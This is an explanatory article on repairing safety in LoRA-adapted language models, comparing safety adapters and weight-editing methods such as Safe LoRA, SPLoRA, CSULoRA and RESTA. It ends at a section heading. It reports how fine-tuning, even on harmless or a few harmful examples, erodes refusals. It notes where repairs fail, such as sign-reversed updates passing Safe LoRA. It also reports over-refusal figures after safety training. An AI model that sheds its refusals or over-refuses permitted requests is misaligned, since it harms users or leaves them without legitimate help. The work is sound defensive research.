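# Restoring and protecting safety in LoRA-adapted language models: safety adapters and weight editing compared

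## LoRA, refusals and the two kinds of repair

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to specialise a large language model with little computation. A developer takes an open model and trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for one job, such as answering medical questions or writing code. The original model stays unchanged. However, a model with a new adapter may start answering harmful requests that the original refused, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Most of the many proposed remedies belong to one of two families. The first puts the refusal behaviour in a separate adapter, or builds the adapter so that it protects refusals. The second computes a correction to existing weights.

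### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. The developer first trains the weights to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. The resulting pre-trained model continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions, so it responds to a harmful question with whatever continuation the training text makes likely.

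Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn the pre-trained model into an instruct model, the version that chats. They start with instruction tuning, which uses pairs of requests and good replies, and often go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce the kinds of replies people prefer. The model learns to refuse during this process because some of the requests are harmful and the preferred response is to decline. Papers on safety often call the instruct model "aligned" and the pre-trained one "unaligned", and several repairs require both.

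Refusal training leaves no separate filter behind. The tendency to refuse sits in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so later training that moves those weights can move the refusals too. And the usual training objective does nothing to prevent this. For each example, with a system prompt s, a user message u and a wanted answer a, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

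Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

which means making the wanted answers as likely as possible. Refusals appear nowhere in that sum unless the examples contain some. If a change improves the arithmetic and also weakens refusals, the objective counts only the improvement.

### What LoRA trains

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the result is a new model as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train only a compact description of the change. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

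W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The user picks the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts, and tuning it is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a typical size in a mid-sized open model, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter for this matrix trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count. A real adapter attaches such a pair to several matrices in many layers, but the file stays small. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4 and cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

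The adapter's file is small, but the adapter can still change every entry of W, because the product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. The low rank limits how varied that change can be. At rank 16, the adapter can write to only 16 independent directions of the matrix's output, though that may be enough to disturb refusals.

An operator can keep an adapter separate and swap it in and out while the original model stays in memory. The operator can also merge the adapter by computing W′ once and saving the result, which runs exactly as fast as the original model. Anyone who still has B and A can undo the merge by subtraction.

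### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

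After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 1.8% to 91.8%. This is not very surprising, since the examples teach the model to comply. More surprisingly, harmless data also weakened safety. One pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 16.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another general set, raised Llama-2's from 0.6% to 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further. These main Llama-2 results come from full fine-tuning, so they establish the problem for fine-tuning in general but not for LoRA in particular.

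More recent evidence does concern LoRA. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained ordinary LoRA adapters on GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and then tested the models on three sets of harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 34% to 39% of the prompts, depending on the set, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B answered 39% to 46%. After training on medical exam questions instead, Llama answered 33% to 38%. When ten harmful examples replaced the harmless data, it answered 69% to 75%.

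The tables with the arithmetic figures give no score for the untuned models, so the size of the rise is uncertain. A separate training run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 7%, which may be close to the original level but is not a matched baseline. The grading is also inconsistent. On one prompt set, the tuned Llama answered 36% of requests, yet 42% of its responses received a top or near-top harmfulness rating. Some responses must have been counted as both refusals and severely harmful, so at least one of the two graders made mistakes.

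The loss is not universal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the same arithmetic problems and found much less harm. They gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts and flagged harmful answers with Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta. For each model, they reported results for the adapter with the highest task accuracy, on the reasonable assumption that a practitioner would deploy that one.

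| Model tuned on GSM8K with LoRA | Measured by | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Asif and Amiri | no matched figure | 34–39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Asif and Amiri | no matched figure | 39–46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 6.8% | 7.0% |
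| Qwen-3-4B | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The same Llama model, with the same kind of adapter and the same training set, gives 34–39% in one laboratory and 6.9% in another. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. In Asif and Amiri's tables the attack success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100%, so they seem to have counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Llama Guard flags only content it classifies as harmful, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models often give safe answers that are not refusals, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous. The prompts also differed, and the training evidently did too, since the tuned models scored 81% and 68% on the arithmetic. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

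In the Canadian experiments, safety generally got worse in the first pass or two over the data and then recovered with further passes, so a user who stops early could end up with a less safe model than one who trains for longer. Nobody has yet explained this pattern. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the harm from benign data so inconsistent across datasets and settings that they mixed 5% unsafe examples into their training data to get a dependable effect. One harmless fine-tune, discussed below with SaLoRA, raised refusals, and the damage to safety varies widely among public fine-tuned models.

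An ordinary adapter may therefore weaken refusals a lot, a little or not at all, and its owner probably cannot tell which from the training data alone.

### Why harmless data can do this

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the results of older training. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer pushes the model towards answering everything. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises a more geometric account, in which the aligned model sits in a "safe basin", a region of possible weight settings where it still refuses harmful requests. If the best weights for the new task lie outside the basin, training moves the model out of it.

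These accounts do not settle whether a model loses the ability to tell that a request is harmful, or keeps that ability and complies anyway. *DataShield* (2026) compared the internal activity of models before and after benign fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in both, but the tendency to comply increased. Asif and Amiri's arithmetic experiment also suggests that the model keeps the ability. The tuned Llama scored about 0.93 out of 1 on a measure of whether its responses show awareness that a request is harmful, while complying with more than a third of the requests.

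Asif and Amiri also offer a more specific mechanism. They located a few directions in the model's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt) that govern refusal. As training progressed, harmful prompts activated these directions less and less, the directions themselves shifted, and attacks succeeded more often. Their clearest demonstration used harmful training examples, though, so it is less certain that training on arithmetic problems weakens refusal in the same way. Still, if the model continues to recognize harm and only the link between recognition and refusal weakens, a repair can restore that link without teaching the model again what harm is.

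### Three measures, and why one is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing:

attack success rate = harmful prompts answered / harmful prompts tried

A lower attack success rate means a safer model. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since many of the prompts are plain harmful requests with no trickery. More importantly, the rate depends on what counts as an answer, and studies use different criteria. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 with a rubric, while Marchenko Breneur and colleagues searched the output for common refusal phrases. Results can also differ within one study. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the Llama-8B model tuned on arithmetic gave fewer harmful answers than before on one set of prompts and more on another. Comparisons between repairs are therefore much more informative when one team tests them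 all with the same judge.

A model can easily achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every prompt, but it would then be useless. The attack success rate doesn't reflect this because it measures only responses to harmful prompts.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, which safety scores alone don't show. Good tests include prompts that merely look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Repairs that train on refusals can raise this rate. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training on adversarial prompts improved an 8-billion-parameter model's safety scores but raised its refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. For harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control fine-tune changed the rate for plain prompts by only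 0.2 percentage points, so the increase came from the adversarial data rather than from LoRA training itself.

Utility is how well the repaired model does the job it was adapted for, together with general tasks. It should be compared with that of both the untuned model and the model with the unrepaired adapter. If a repair to an adapter trained to answer medical questions lowers the attack success rate but also returns medical accuracy to the untuned model's level, it has undone the adaptation, and removing the adapter would have been easier.

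Marchenko Breneur and colleagues combine these measures into a single number by multiplying utility by the share of harmful prompts that the model did not answer. A Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model LoRA-tuned on their partly unsafe data had a utility of 82.96% and an attack success rate of 60.58%, so it scores 82.96 × (1 − 0.6058) = 32.7. The untuned model, which is worse at the task but rarely unsafe, scores 71.6. The always-refusing program scores zero, as it should. But the product barely measures over-refusal, because the utility test consists of ordinary instructions, which rarely provoke a mistaken refusal. It also sets a fixed weighting of safety against usefulness that a children's tutoring service and a security research team would not both accept. For these reasons, it is better to see the numbers separately.

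Incoherent output can distort these safety measurements. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a set of science questions whose answers are single letters, and the share of harmful answers appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7%. When they read the outputs, they found that models tuned this way often answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and that Llama Guard had flagged many of these replies as unsafe. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would also count a bare "C" as harmful, because it contains no refusal. Losing the ability to hold a conversation is a real defect, but a single-letter reply gives nobody dangerous information. Reading a sample of the replies is an easy way to catch this error.

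### Sorting the repairs

A safety adapter is a removable low-rank module that adds refusal behaviour to a model. It is trained, usually on examples of good refusals, and then used alongside the task adapter. A weight edit is a computed change to the existing weights of the adapter or the whole model, made without training a new module for that model. The computation often starts from a safety vector, the difference between the weights of a safe model and those of an unsafe version of it.

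A user most needs to know three things that these two labels do not settle: what each method changes, when it acts, and what the person making the repair must have access to.

| Repair | What it changes | When it acts | What the repairer must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety adapter | adds a second module, merged in or switched on per request | after fine-tuning, or while the model is answering | safety examples to train the module on |
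| SaLoRA | the design and starting values of the task adapter | before and during fine-tuning | safety prompts, and control of the training |
| Safe LoRA | the trained task adapter | after fine-tuning | the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model |
| RESTA | the weights of the fine-tuned model | after fine-tuning | a safety vector |
| SafeMERGE | selected layers of the fine-tuned model | after fine-tuning | a safe model to merge from |

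Two later cases concern scale. NeWTral produces a different correction for each adapter, while the Safety Direction Adapter is a single patch for many public models.

The timing categories used here come from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) that sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. In the survey's experiments, defences built for one phase rarely coped with attacks from another, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Li and colleagues also treat timing as independent of the model's starting state. A post-hoc repair, made after fine-tuning, may be applied to a model built on an instruct version or to one built directly on a pre-trained version that never learned to refuse. The second kind of model has no earlier refusal behaviour to restore, so the repair has to bring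 it in from somewhere else.

The choice of repair often depends on which data and weights the repairer has. Someone who trained the adapter has the data and can retrain it, so they can use SaLoRA. Someone who downloaded a finished adapter has neither the data nor control over the training. They can still use Safe LoRA if the model's developer released both the pre-trained and the instruct weights, because the method needs no data. If the developer released only the instruct weights, they need a safety module or vector made by someone else, or a method that works from the adapter alone.

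The two families also overlap. A safety adapter becomes a weight edit once it is merged into a model, because the saved file contains one matrix W′ and doesn't record which part came from the safety module. A weight edit can also be saved as an adapter, as in the repair that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose. Their method uses the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model to decide which parts of a trained adapter to shrink, with no further training. It then splits the corrected change back into two small matrices and saves them as an ordinary LoRA adapter of the original rank.

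Multiplying B by A converts an adapter into a weight change without loss. The reverse conversion is exact only if the weight change has a rank no higher than the adapter allows. Otherwise it keeps only the r strongest directions, and some of the safety correction may be lost. A safety vector taken from two complete models usually has far too high a rank to fit in an adapter. Its owner can store it as a large file, or use an approximation and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

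## Safe LoRA: projecting a trained adapter

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repairs a finished adapter by comparing it with the change the developer made when turning the pre-trained model into the instruct model. In layers where the two have little in common, it keeps only the part of the adapter that they share. This makes sense only if the developer's change points in the directions that matter for safety, so that an adapter that departs from them tends to weaken refusals. Hsu and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis and support it with experiments.

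### The calculation, step by step

The repairer treats each adapted matrix separately (papers on these methods call each one a layer) and begins with a subtraction:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V is a safety vector for that one matrix, usually the instruct weights minus the pre-trained ones. The repairer then builds a projector from V:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and the superscript −1 means the matrix inverse. Multiplying an update by Ĉ keeps the part that lies in V's output directions and removes the rest.

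The next step is to apply Ĉ to the adapter's update, ΔW = BA, and measure how much the update changed. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖ĈΔW‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the projection changed nothing, and a cosine near 0 means almost all of the update lay outside V's directions.

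Finally, the repairer picks a threshold τ and replaces ΔW with ĈΔW in every layer whose cosine falls below τ, leaving the other layers unchanged. The repairer can instead fix the number of layers to project and choose those with the lowest cosines.

The result is still an ordinary LoRA adapter. Because Ĉ(BA) equals (ĈB)A, only B, one of the adapter's two small matrices, has to change, as Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeMERGE*. The correction can therefore be saved in the adapter's file without loss.

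### A worked example

In a simple example with two-entry matrices, the alignment direction V is (1, 0) and the adapter's update is (0.6, 0.8). The projector keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, which gives (0.6, 0). The dot product of the original and projected updates is 0.36, and their lengths are 1 and 0.6, so their cosine is 0.36 / (1 × 0.6) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the layer fails the test, so Safe LoRA replaces its update with (0.6, 0).

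If the adapter stored what it learned about medicine in the second number, the repair has deleted all of it, and this layer no longer helps with the task. If the second number only weakened refusals, the repair has removed exactly what it should. The calculation is the same in both cases because V contains no information about the task. A threshold of 0.5 would have left the whole update in place, whether or not it was harmful.

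The test also ignores the sign of an update. An update of (−1, 0) would exactly cancel the developer's change and return this layer to its pre-trained state, which would harm refusals about as much as an adapter could. But because the update lies entirely along V, its cosine is 1 and no threshold would flag it. Safe LoRA can therefore detect an update orthogonal to the alignment directions, but not one that reverses the developer's change along them. Hsu and colleagues don't report how often real adapters cause such reversals.

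### What the faster formula changes

Computing the inverse in Ĉ is slow, so Hsu and colleagues also give a cheaper version:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Computing C took 0.0086 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, while computing Ĉ took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times longer. The paper uses C for its main results and presents it as an approximation, but C differs from a projection in important ways.

One difference is that the faster formula's result depends on the size of V. If V were (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), the exact projector would still turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0), but the faster formula would give (0.06, 0), shrinking the part that should be kept. A V longer than (1, 0) would enlarge that part.

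The other difference is that C weights directions by how strongly the developer changed them. Suppose alignment changed the first output with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.1. The exact projector treats both as alignment directions and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the cosine is 1. C scales each direction by the square of its strength and gives roughly (0.60, 0.01). The cosine falls to 0.61, which is below a threshold of 0.7 and triggers the replacement.

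This weighting probably accounts for most of the method's effect in practice. Hsu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices in Llama-2-7B, which are square. For a square V, the inverse in the exact formula exists only if V itself is invertible, and the formula then reduces to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The exact projector can change an adapter only if V leaves some output directions untouched, and the difference between two complete models rarely does.

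It is therefore odd that the exact version worked in the published comparison. On an adapter trained only on harmful examples, it lowered the average harmfulness score assigned by GPT-4 to 1.18 out of 5, compared with 1.055 for the faster formula and 4.66 with no repair, so the computed matrix can't have been the identity. Rounding errors in a nearly singular matrix might explain this, but Hsu and colleagues don't discuss the problem. The faster formula also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, at 6.34 out of 10 against 5.96.

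### The original experiments

Hsu and colleagues attached rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Gemma model. They trained the adapters on three kinds of data: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogues to summarise mixed with the same 100 harmful examples, and the harmless Alpaca instructions. The attack success rate below is the share of replies that contain no refusal phrase. Utility is the MT-Bench score or, for summaries, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

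| Model and training data | Layers projected | Utility, before and after repair | Attack success rate: untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmful only | all | 4.54 → 6.34 | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% |
| Llama-2, dialogues and harmful | 7 of 64 | 50.66% → 49.79% | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | not given | 5.06 → 5.62 | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3, harmful only | all | 5.85 → 5.05 | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% |
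| Llama-3, dialogues and harmful | about 35% | 49.37% → 49.04% | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% |
| Gemma, dialogues and harmful | not given | 49.95% → 46.49% | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% |

The harmful-only rows are weak evidence, even though they look the most impressive. Those adapters had learned nothing worth keeping, and projecting all their layers produced models that score almost the same as the untuned ones, so deleting the adapters would have worked just as well.

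The second row is much better evidence. The untuned Llama-2 scored 34% on summaries, so the adapter had improved summarization, and the repair kept nearly all of that gain while removing most of the harm. It changed only 7 of 64 layers, at a threshold of 0.35. The repair also worked on Llama-3, though adding safety examples to the training data did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 8.48% and a ROUGE score of 48.92%. On Gemma, the repaired model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts.

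The Alpaca row needs some caution because the judge counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The tuned model avoided refusal phrases 86.67% of the time, but GPT-4 gave its replies an average harmfulness score of only 2.25, so many of the counted replies can't have been very harmful. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama-3 here because, at a sensible learning rate, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its attack success rate by only about 3 percentage points.

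Choosing how many layers to project is harder than the table suggests. When the harmful share of the dialogue data rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%, Hsu and colleagues projected 7, 18 and 34 layers, and the repaired models answered between 9% and 12% of harmful prompts each time. But someone with a downloaded adapter doesn't know the harmful share. The similarities may give a hint. On a summary score that is higher when projection changes the adapter less, the Alpaca adapter for Llama-2 got 0.80 and the harmful-only one got 0.45. Nobody has turned this into a rule for setting the threshold, though. Djuhera and colleagues searched thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and found, as expected, that projecting more layers improved safety but lowered utility.

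### Choosing the reference pair

V includes everything the developer changed between the two releases. Some of that change comes from refusal training, but much of it comes from training the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. An adapter could differ from V because its output format is unusual, and Safe LoRA would treat that difference as a sign of danger.

A pair of models that differ only in safety should give a cleaner V. To try this, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful data until it stopped refusing, then used the result as the unaligned model. They recommend the released pair, which needs no extra training, because harmfulness scores after repair were extremely close with either unaligned model. However, they ran this comparison on an adapter trained purely on harmful examples, which had no useful skill to protect, so it gives little evidence about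 whether the cleaner pair would do less damage to task performance.

For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, Djuhera and colleagues built the alignment directions once with the pre-trained model and once with a model they had safety-tuned on 500 examples. The two versions gave mostly the same projections and differed mainly in where the threshold should be set. But they report that an off-the-shelf instruct model was "not sufficient". Their appendix gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't name the other model in each subtraction, so it is hard to tell which combination failed. They also say that instruct models are generally aligned well enough for this purpose, so Qwen-2 looks like an exception.

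This may be because Qwen-2 was less safe to begin with. Before any task training, it gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the prompts in DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, compared with 5.0% for Llama-2-Chat. The 500 safety examples lowered Qwen-2's rate to 6.8%. If the supposedly safe model in a pair isn't very safe, subtracting another model from it can't reveal much about refusal. Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the layers in Llama-3, compared with 11% in Llama-2. They similarly judged that Llama-3's alignment was weaker, which made its alignment matrix less effective.

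Anyone repairing an adapter this way should therefore measure the reference model's attack success rate before building a projection from it. They should also choose the threshold again whenever the model pair changes, using a value that worked for another model family only as a starting point.

### Deleting whole layers: SPLoRA and S3LoRA

*Safe Pruning LoRA*, or SPLoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the reference pair and the projection but deletes the adapter from the worst layers, leaving only the original weights there. In the two-number example, a pruned update becomes (0, 0), losing even the part that aligned with V.

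They also choose the layers differently. In place of the cosine they take the distance d between the update and its projection, and rescale it:

score = (largest d − smallest d) / (interquartile range of d) × (d − average d)

The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If these statistics cover all the adapter's layers, as the formula for the average implies, the rescaling can't change the ranking, so pruning the ten highest scores is the same as pruning the ten largest plain distances.

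Unlike the cosine used in Safe LoRA, the distance used in SPLoRA depends on the size of an update. An update of (0.06, 0.08) has the same cosine as (0.6, 0.8), but its distance from its projection is 0.08 instead of 0.8. Safe LoRA treats the two alike, while SPLoRA prunes the larger one first. Pruning the larger one first seems reasonable, because a tiny deviation probably does little harm. In tests by Ao and colleagues, the layers selected by distance were spread throughout the network, while those selected by cosine were mostly the first and last ones.

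The SPLoRA paper trained adapters on dialogues mixed with 100 harmful examples and pruned ten layers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate fell from 25.32% to 6.92%, while the ROUGE score fell only slightly, from 31.04 to 30.86. In the paper's run of Safe LoRA, the attack success rate was 8.57% and the ROUGE score was 29.15. Gemma-7B was again difficult, with SPLoRA lowering the attack success rate from 70.46% to 25.64% and Safe LoRA lowering it to 33.56%.

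A variant that projects the chosen layers instead of pruning them scored 6.73% on Llama-2, slightly better than pruning. On that model, the gain over Safe LoRA seems to come from choosing different layers, and pruning adds nothing. On Gemma, the variant scored 29.65%, worse than pruning, so pruning helped there.

These margins are small, and some of the figures look unreliable. Pruning 5, 10, 15 and 20 layers of the Llama-2 adapter gave rates of 7.93%, 6.92%, 7.56% and 8.62%. The untuned model scores 5.22%, so removing more of the adapter should eventually lower the rate. The rise after ten layers may be noise. Ao and colleagues also report an average harmfulness score of 0.79 for an adapter trained on Alpaca, although the lowest score on the scale is 1.

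SPLoRA still needs both reference models, and these aren't always available. *S3LoRA* (Ao and Rumchurn, 2025) cites models such as GPT-J-6B that have only a pre-trained release. This isn't a very strong example, because a model that never learned to refuse has no refusals to restore. The paper's better example is LLaVA-Med, a medical model built on LLaVA, an image-and-text model that came from Llama. The difference between two Llama releases doesn't include the changes made by this later training, so a projector built from it may no longer fit.

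S3LoRA looks only at the adapter. It first evens out the rows and columns of each update so that a few extreme entries don't dominate, and then computes singular values, which measure how strongly the update acts in each of its independent directions. The score for a layer is the share that belongs to the strongest direction:

sharpness = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₕ)

An update with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.7, and one with four equal singular values scores 0.25. Ao and Rumchurn prune the ten layers with the highest scores. They also multiply all the singular values by the update's average row and column lengths to restore information about its size, but this has almost no effect on the score because a common factor cancels out of the ratio.

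The score does not use any safety information. A sharp update might be unstable, as the researchers argue, or it might come from a task that the adapter learned cleanly in one direction. They acknowledge that the method assumes a general link between sharpness and risk.

The experiments don't establish that link. Two of them trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to plan tasks for software agents, and in both the adapter hadn't weakened refusals. On one set, the attack success rate was 3.65% for the untuned model, 2.36% with the adapter and 1.23% after S3LoRA. On the other, the rates were 22.14%, 21.15% and 16.34%, and SPLoRA's was slightly lower at 15.74%. The Alpaca result is more relevant because S3LoRA reduced the rate from 25.31% to 4.75%, compared with 5.64% for SPLoRA and 7.54% for Safe LoRA. Pruning ten layers at random would show whether the sharpness score matters or whether removing part of the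 adapter is enough, but Ao and Rumchurn don't report such a control.

Two papers also report identical utility figures for different experiments. For Gemma-7B trained on dialogues, Ao and Rumchurn give ROUGE scores of 35.35, 36.24, 36.03, 36.91 and 37.82 for five methods. Ao and colleagues give the same five numbers in the same order for Llama-3-8B trained on data that included harmful examples, and two of the five methods differ. At least one of these tables is probably wrong, so the claim that pruning preserves or even improves utility needs independent confirmation.

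### Shrinking instead of deleting: CSULoRA

Safe LoRA and SPLoRA both make an all-or-nothing decision about each layer. CSULoRA, the 2026 method by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, corrects every layer by an amount that depends on how far it strays. It starts from the same V but keeps only the strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of V's squared size. This cut-off leaves some directions outside the alignment subspace, so the projector has something to remove even when V is square and invertible.

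They consider input directions as well as output directions, which splits each update into four blocks. One block lies within the alignment directions on both sides, two lie within them on one side only, and the last lies outside on both. The corrected update X is the one that minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²

The first term keeps X close to the original adapter. The second penalises the three blocks that are not fully aligned. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution that leaves the fully aligned block unchanged and shrinks each of the others to 1/(1 + λ_b) times its original value.

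The penalty λ_b is the block's squared size divided by a reference value. The reference value is the squared size of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update. In the two-number example, the aligned part has squared size 0.36 and the rest has 0.64. The reference value is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41, the penalty is 0.64 / 0.41 = 1.56, and the second number shrinks to 0.8 / (1 + 1.56) = 0.31. Safe LoRA returned (0.6, 0), while CSULoRA returns (0.6, 0.31), which keeps 39% of a number the task may need.

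For an update that strays less, such as (0.96, 0.28), the second number keeps about 93% of its size. An update entirely in one unaligned block keeps just under 5%. But an update that points opposite to V falls in the fully aligned block, so CSULoRA leaves it unchanged, as Safe LoRA does.

Shrinking the blocks by different amounts can double the rank of the update, so fitting the result back into the original adapter loses a little of the correction.

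Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on adapters trained to follow detailed instructions, with 5% unsafe examples mixed into the training data. They measured utility by the score on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit.

| Repair | Llama-3.2-3B utility | Llama-3.2-3B attack success rate | Gemma-3-4B utility | Gemma-3-4B attack success rate |
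|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 73.57% | 2.69% | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| LoRA, no repair | 82.96% | 60.58% | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89% | 62.12% | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| SPLoRA | 81.21% | 52.31% | 86.77% | 50.19% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% | 85.78% | 1.35% |

CSULoRA was the safest of these on both models. The repaired adapter kept only 60% of the original adapter's gain in utility on Llama, but lost none of it on Gemma.

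Safe LoRA's results in the table depend heavily on the threshold. The same threshold of 0.5 nearly restored Gemma's original safety but did nothing for Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default settings for the older methods, whereas a careful user would have noticed the failure on Llama and tried a higher threshold. The comparison is therefore fair for someone who runs each method with its default settings, but it may understate what a tuned Safe LoRA can do. CSULoRA doesn't need that tuning, which is a real advantage if it holds for models other than these two small ones.

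Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment subspace is only a proxy. It may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with unrelated learning, and they cite work that questions whether safety occupies separate directions in a model. On both models, the repaired adapter answered fewer harmful prompts than the untuned model, which could mean better safety or a greater tendency to refuse everything. IFEval can't show which, and none of the papers on these four methods reports an over-refusal rate.

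## RESTA and SafeMERGE: adding or merging safe weights

Safe LoRA and its successors repair an adapter by removing or shrinking parts of it. RESTA instead adds a correction to the fine-tuned weights. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) based the method on task arithmetic, which treats the weight change from fine-tuning as a vector. Adding this vector to a model strengthens the behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour.

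### Adding back what fine-tuning removed

RESTA rests on the assumption that fine-tuning a safe model does two things at once. It adds a change T that the task needs, and it removes some amount λ of the safety vector V:

tuned = safe + T − λV

The repairer picks a coefficient γ and adds that much of V back:

repaired = tuned + γV = safe + T − (λ − γ)V

If γ equals λ, the unwanted change cancels and only T remains. But nobody can observe λ directly, and it probably differs between adapters.

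Bhardwaj and colleagues made V by training a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracting the copy's weights from the original's. The copy still follows instructions, so the difference should mostly concern refusal. They did not subtract the pre-trained weights from the instruct weights, as Safe LoRA does, because that difference also includes what the model learned about being helpful. The same V can be reused for every adapter trained on that model.

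When the unsafe copy is a LoRA adapter, V is that adapter with its sign reversed. Negating either B or A, but not both, reverses the sign, since (−B)(−A) equals BA. The task adapter plus this correction fits exactly into one adapter whose rank is the sum of the two ranks, so the repair doesn't require a new copy of the whole model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, which are (1.0, 1.0) in the safe version and (1.0, 0.2) in the unsafe copy, so V is (0, 0.8). A user's fine-tuning moves the safe model to (1.5, 0.6). Adding half of V gives (1.5, 0.6 + 0.4) = (1.5, 1.0). The first weight keeps its fine-tuned value because V is zero there, and the second returns to its safe value.

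RESTA repairs the model if the fall in the second weight only weakened refusals. But a poison-control service might have trained its model to discuss toxic doses that the original wouldn't, and the lower weight might be what lets it do so. RESTA makes the same calculation in both cases, as Safe LoRA does, so it would then undo the service's training.

The amount of V added also matters. If fine-tuning had left the second weight at 1.0, adding half of V would raise it to 1.4, past its safe value, and the model might begin refusing harmless requests. If fine-tuning had lowered the weight to 0.2, adding the same amount would raise it only to 0.6.

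Safe LoRA would do badly here. The fine-tuning update is (0.5, −0.4), and its cosine with its projection onto V is about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.7, that is low enough for Safe LoRA to replace the update with (0, −0.4). This removes what the model learned from the task and keeps the damage to safety. RESTA can correct a reversal like this because adding V moves the weight back in the direction of V.

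### What DARE drops

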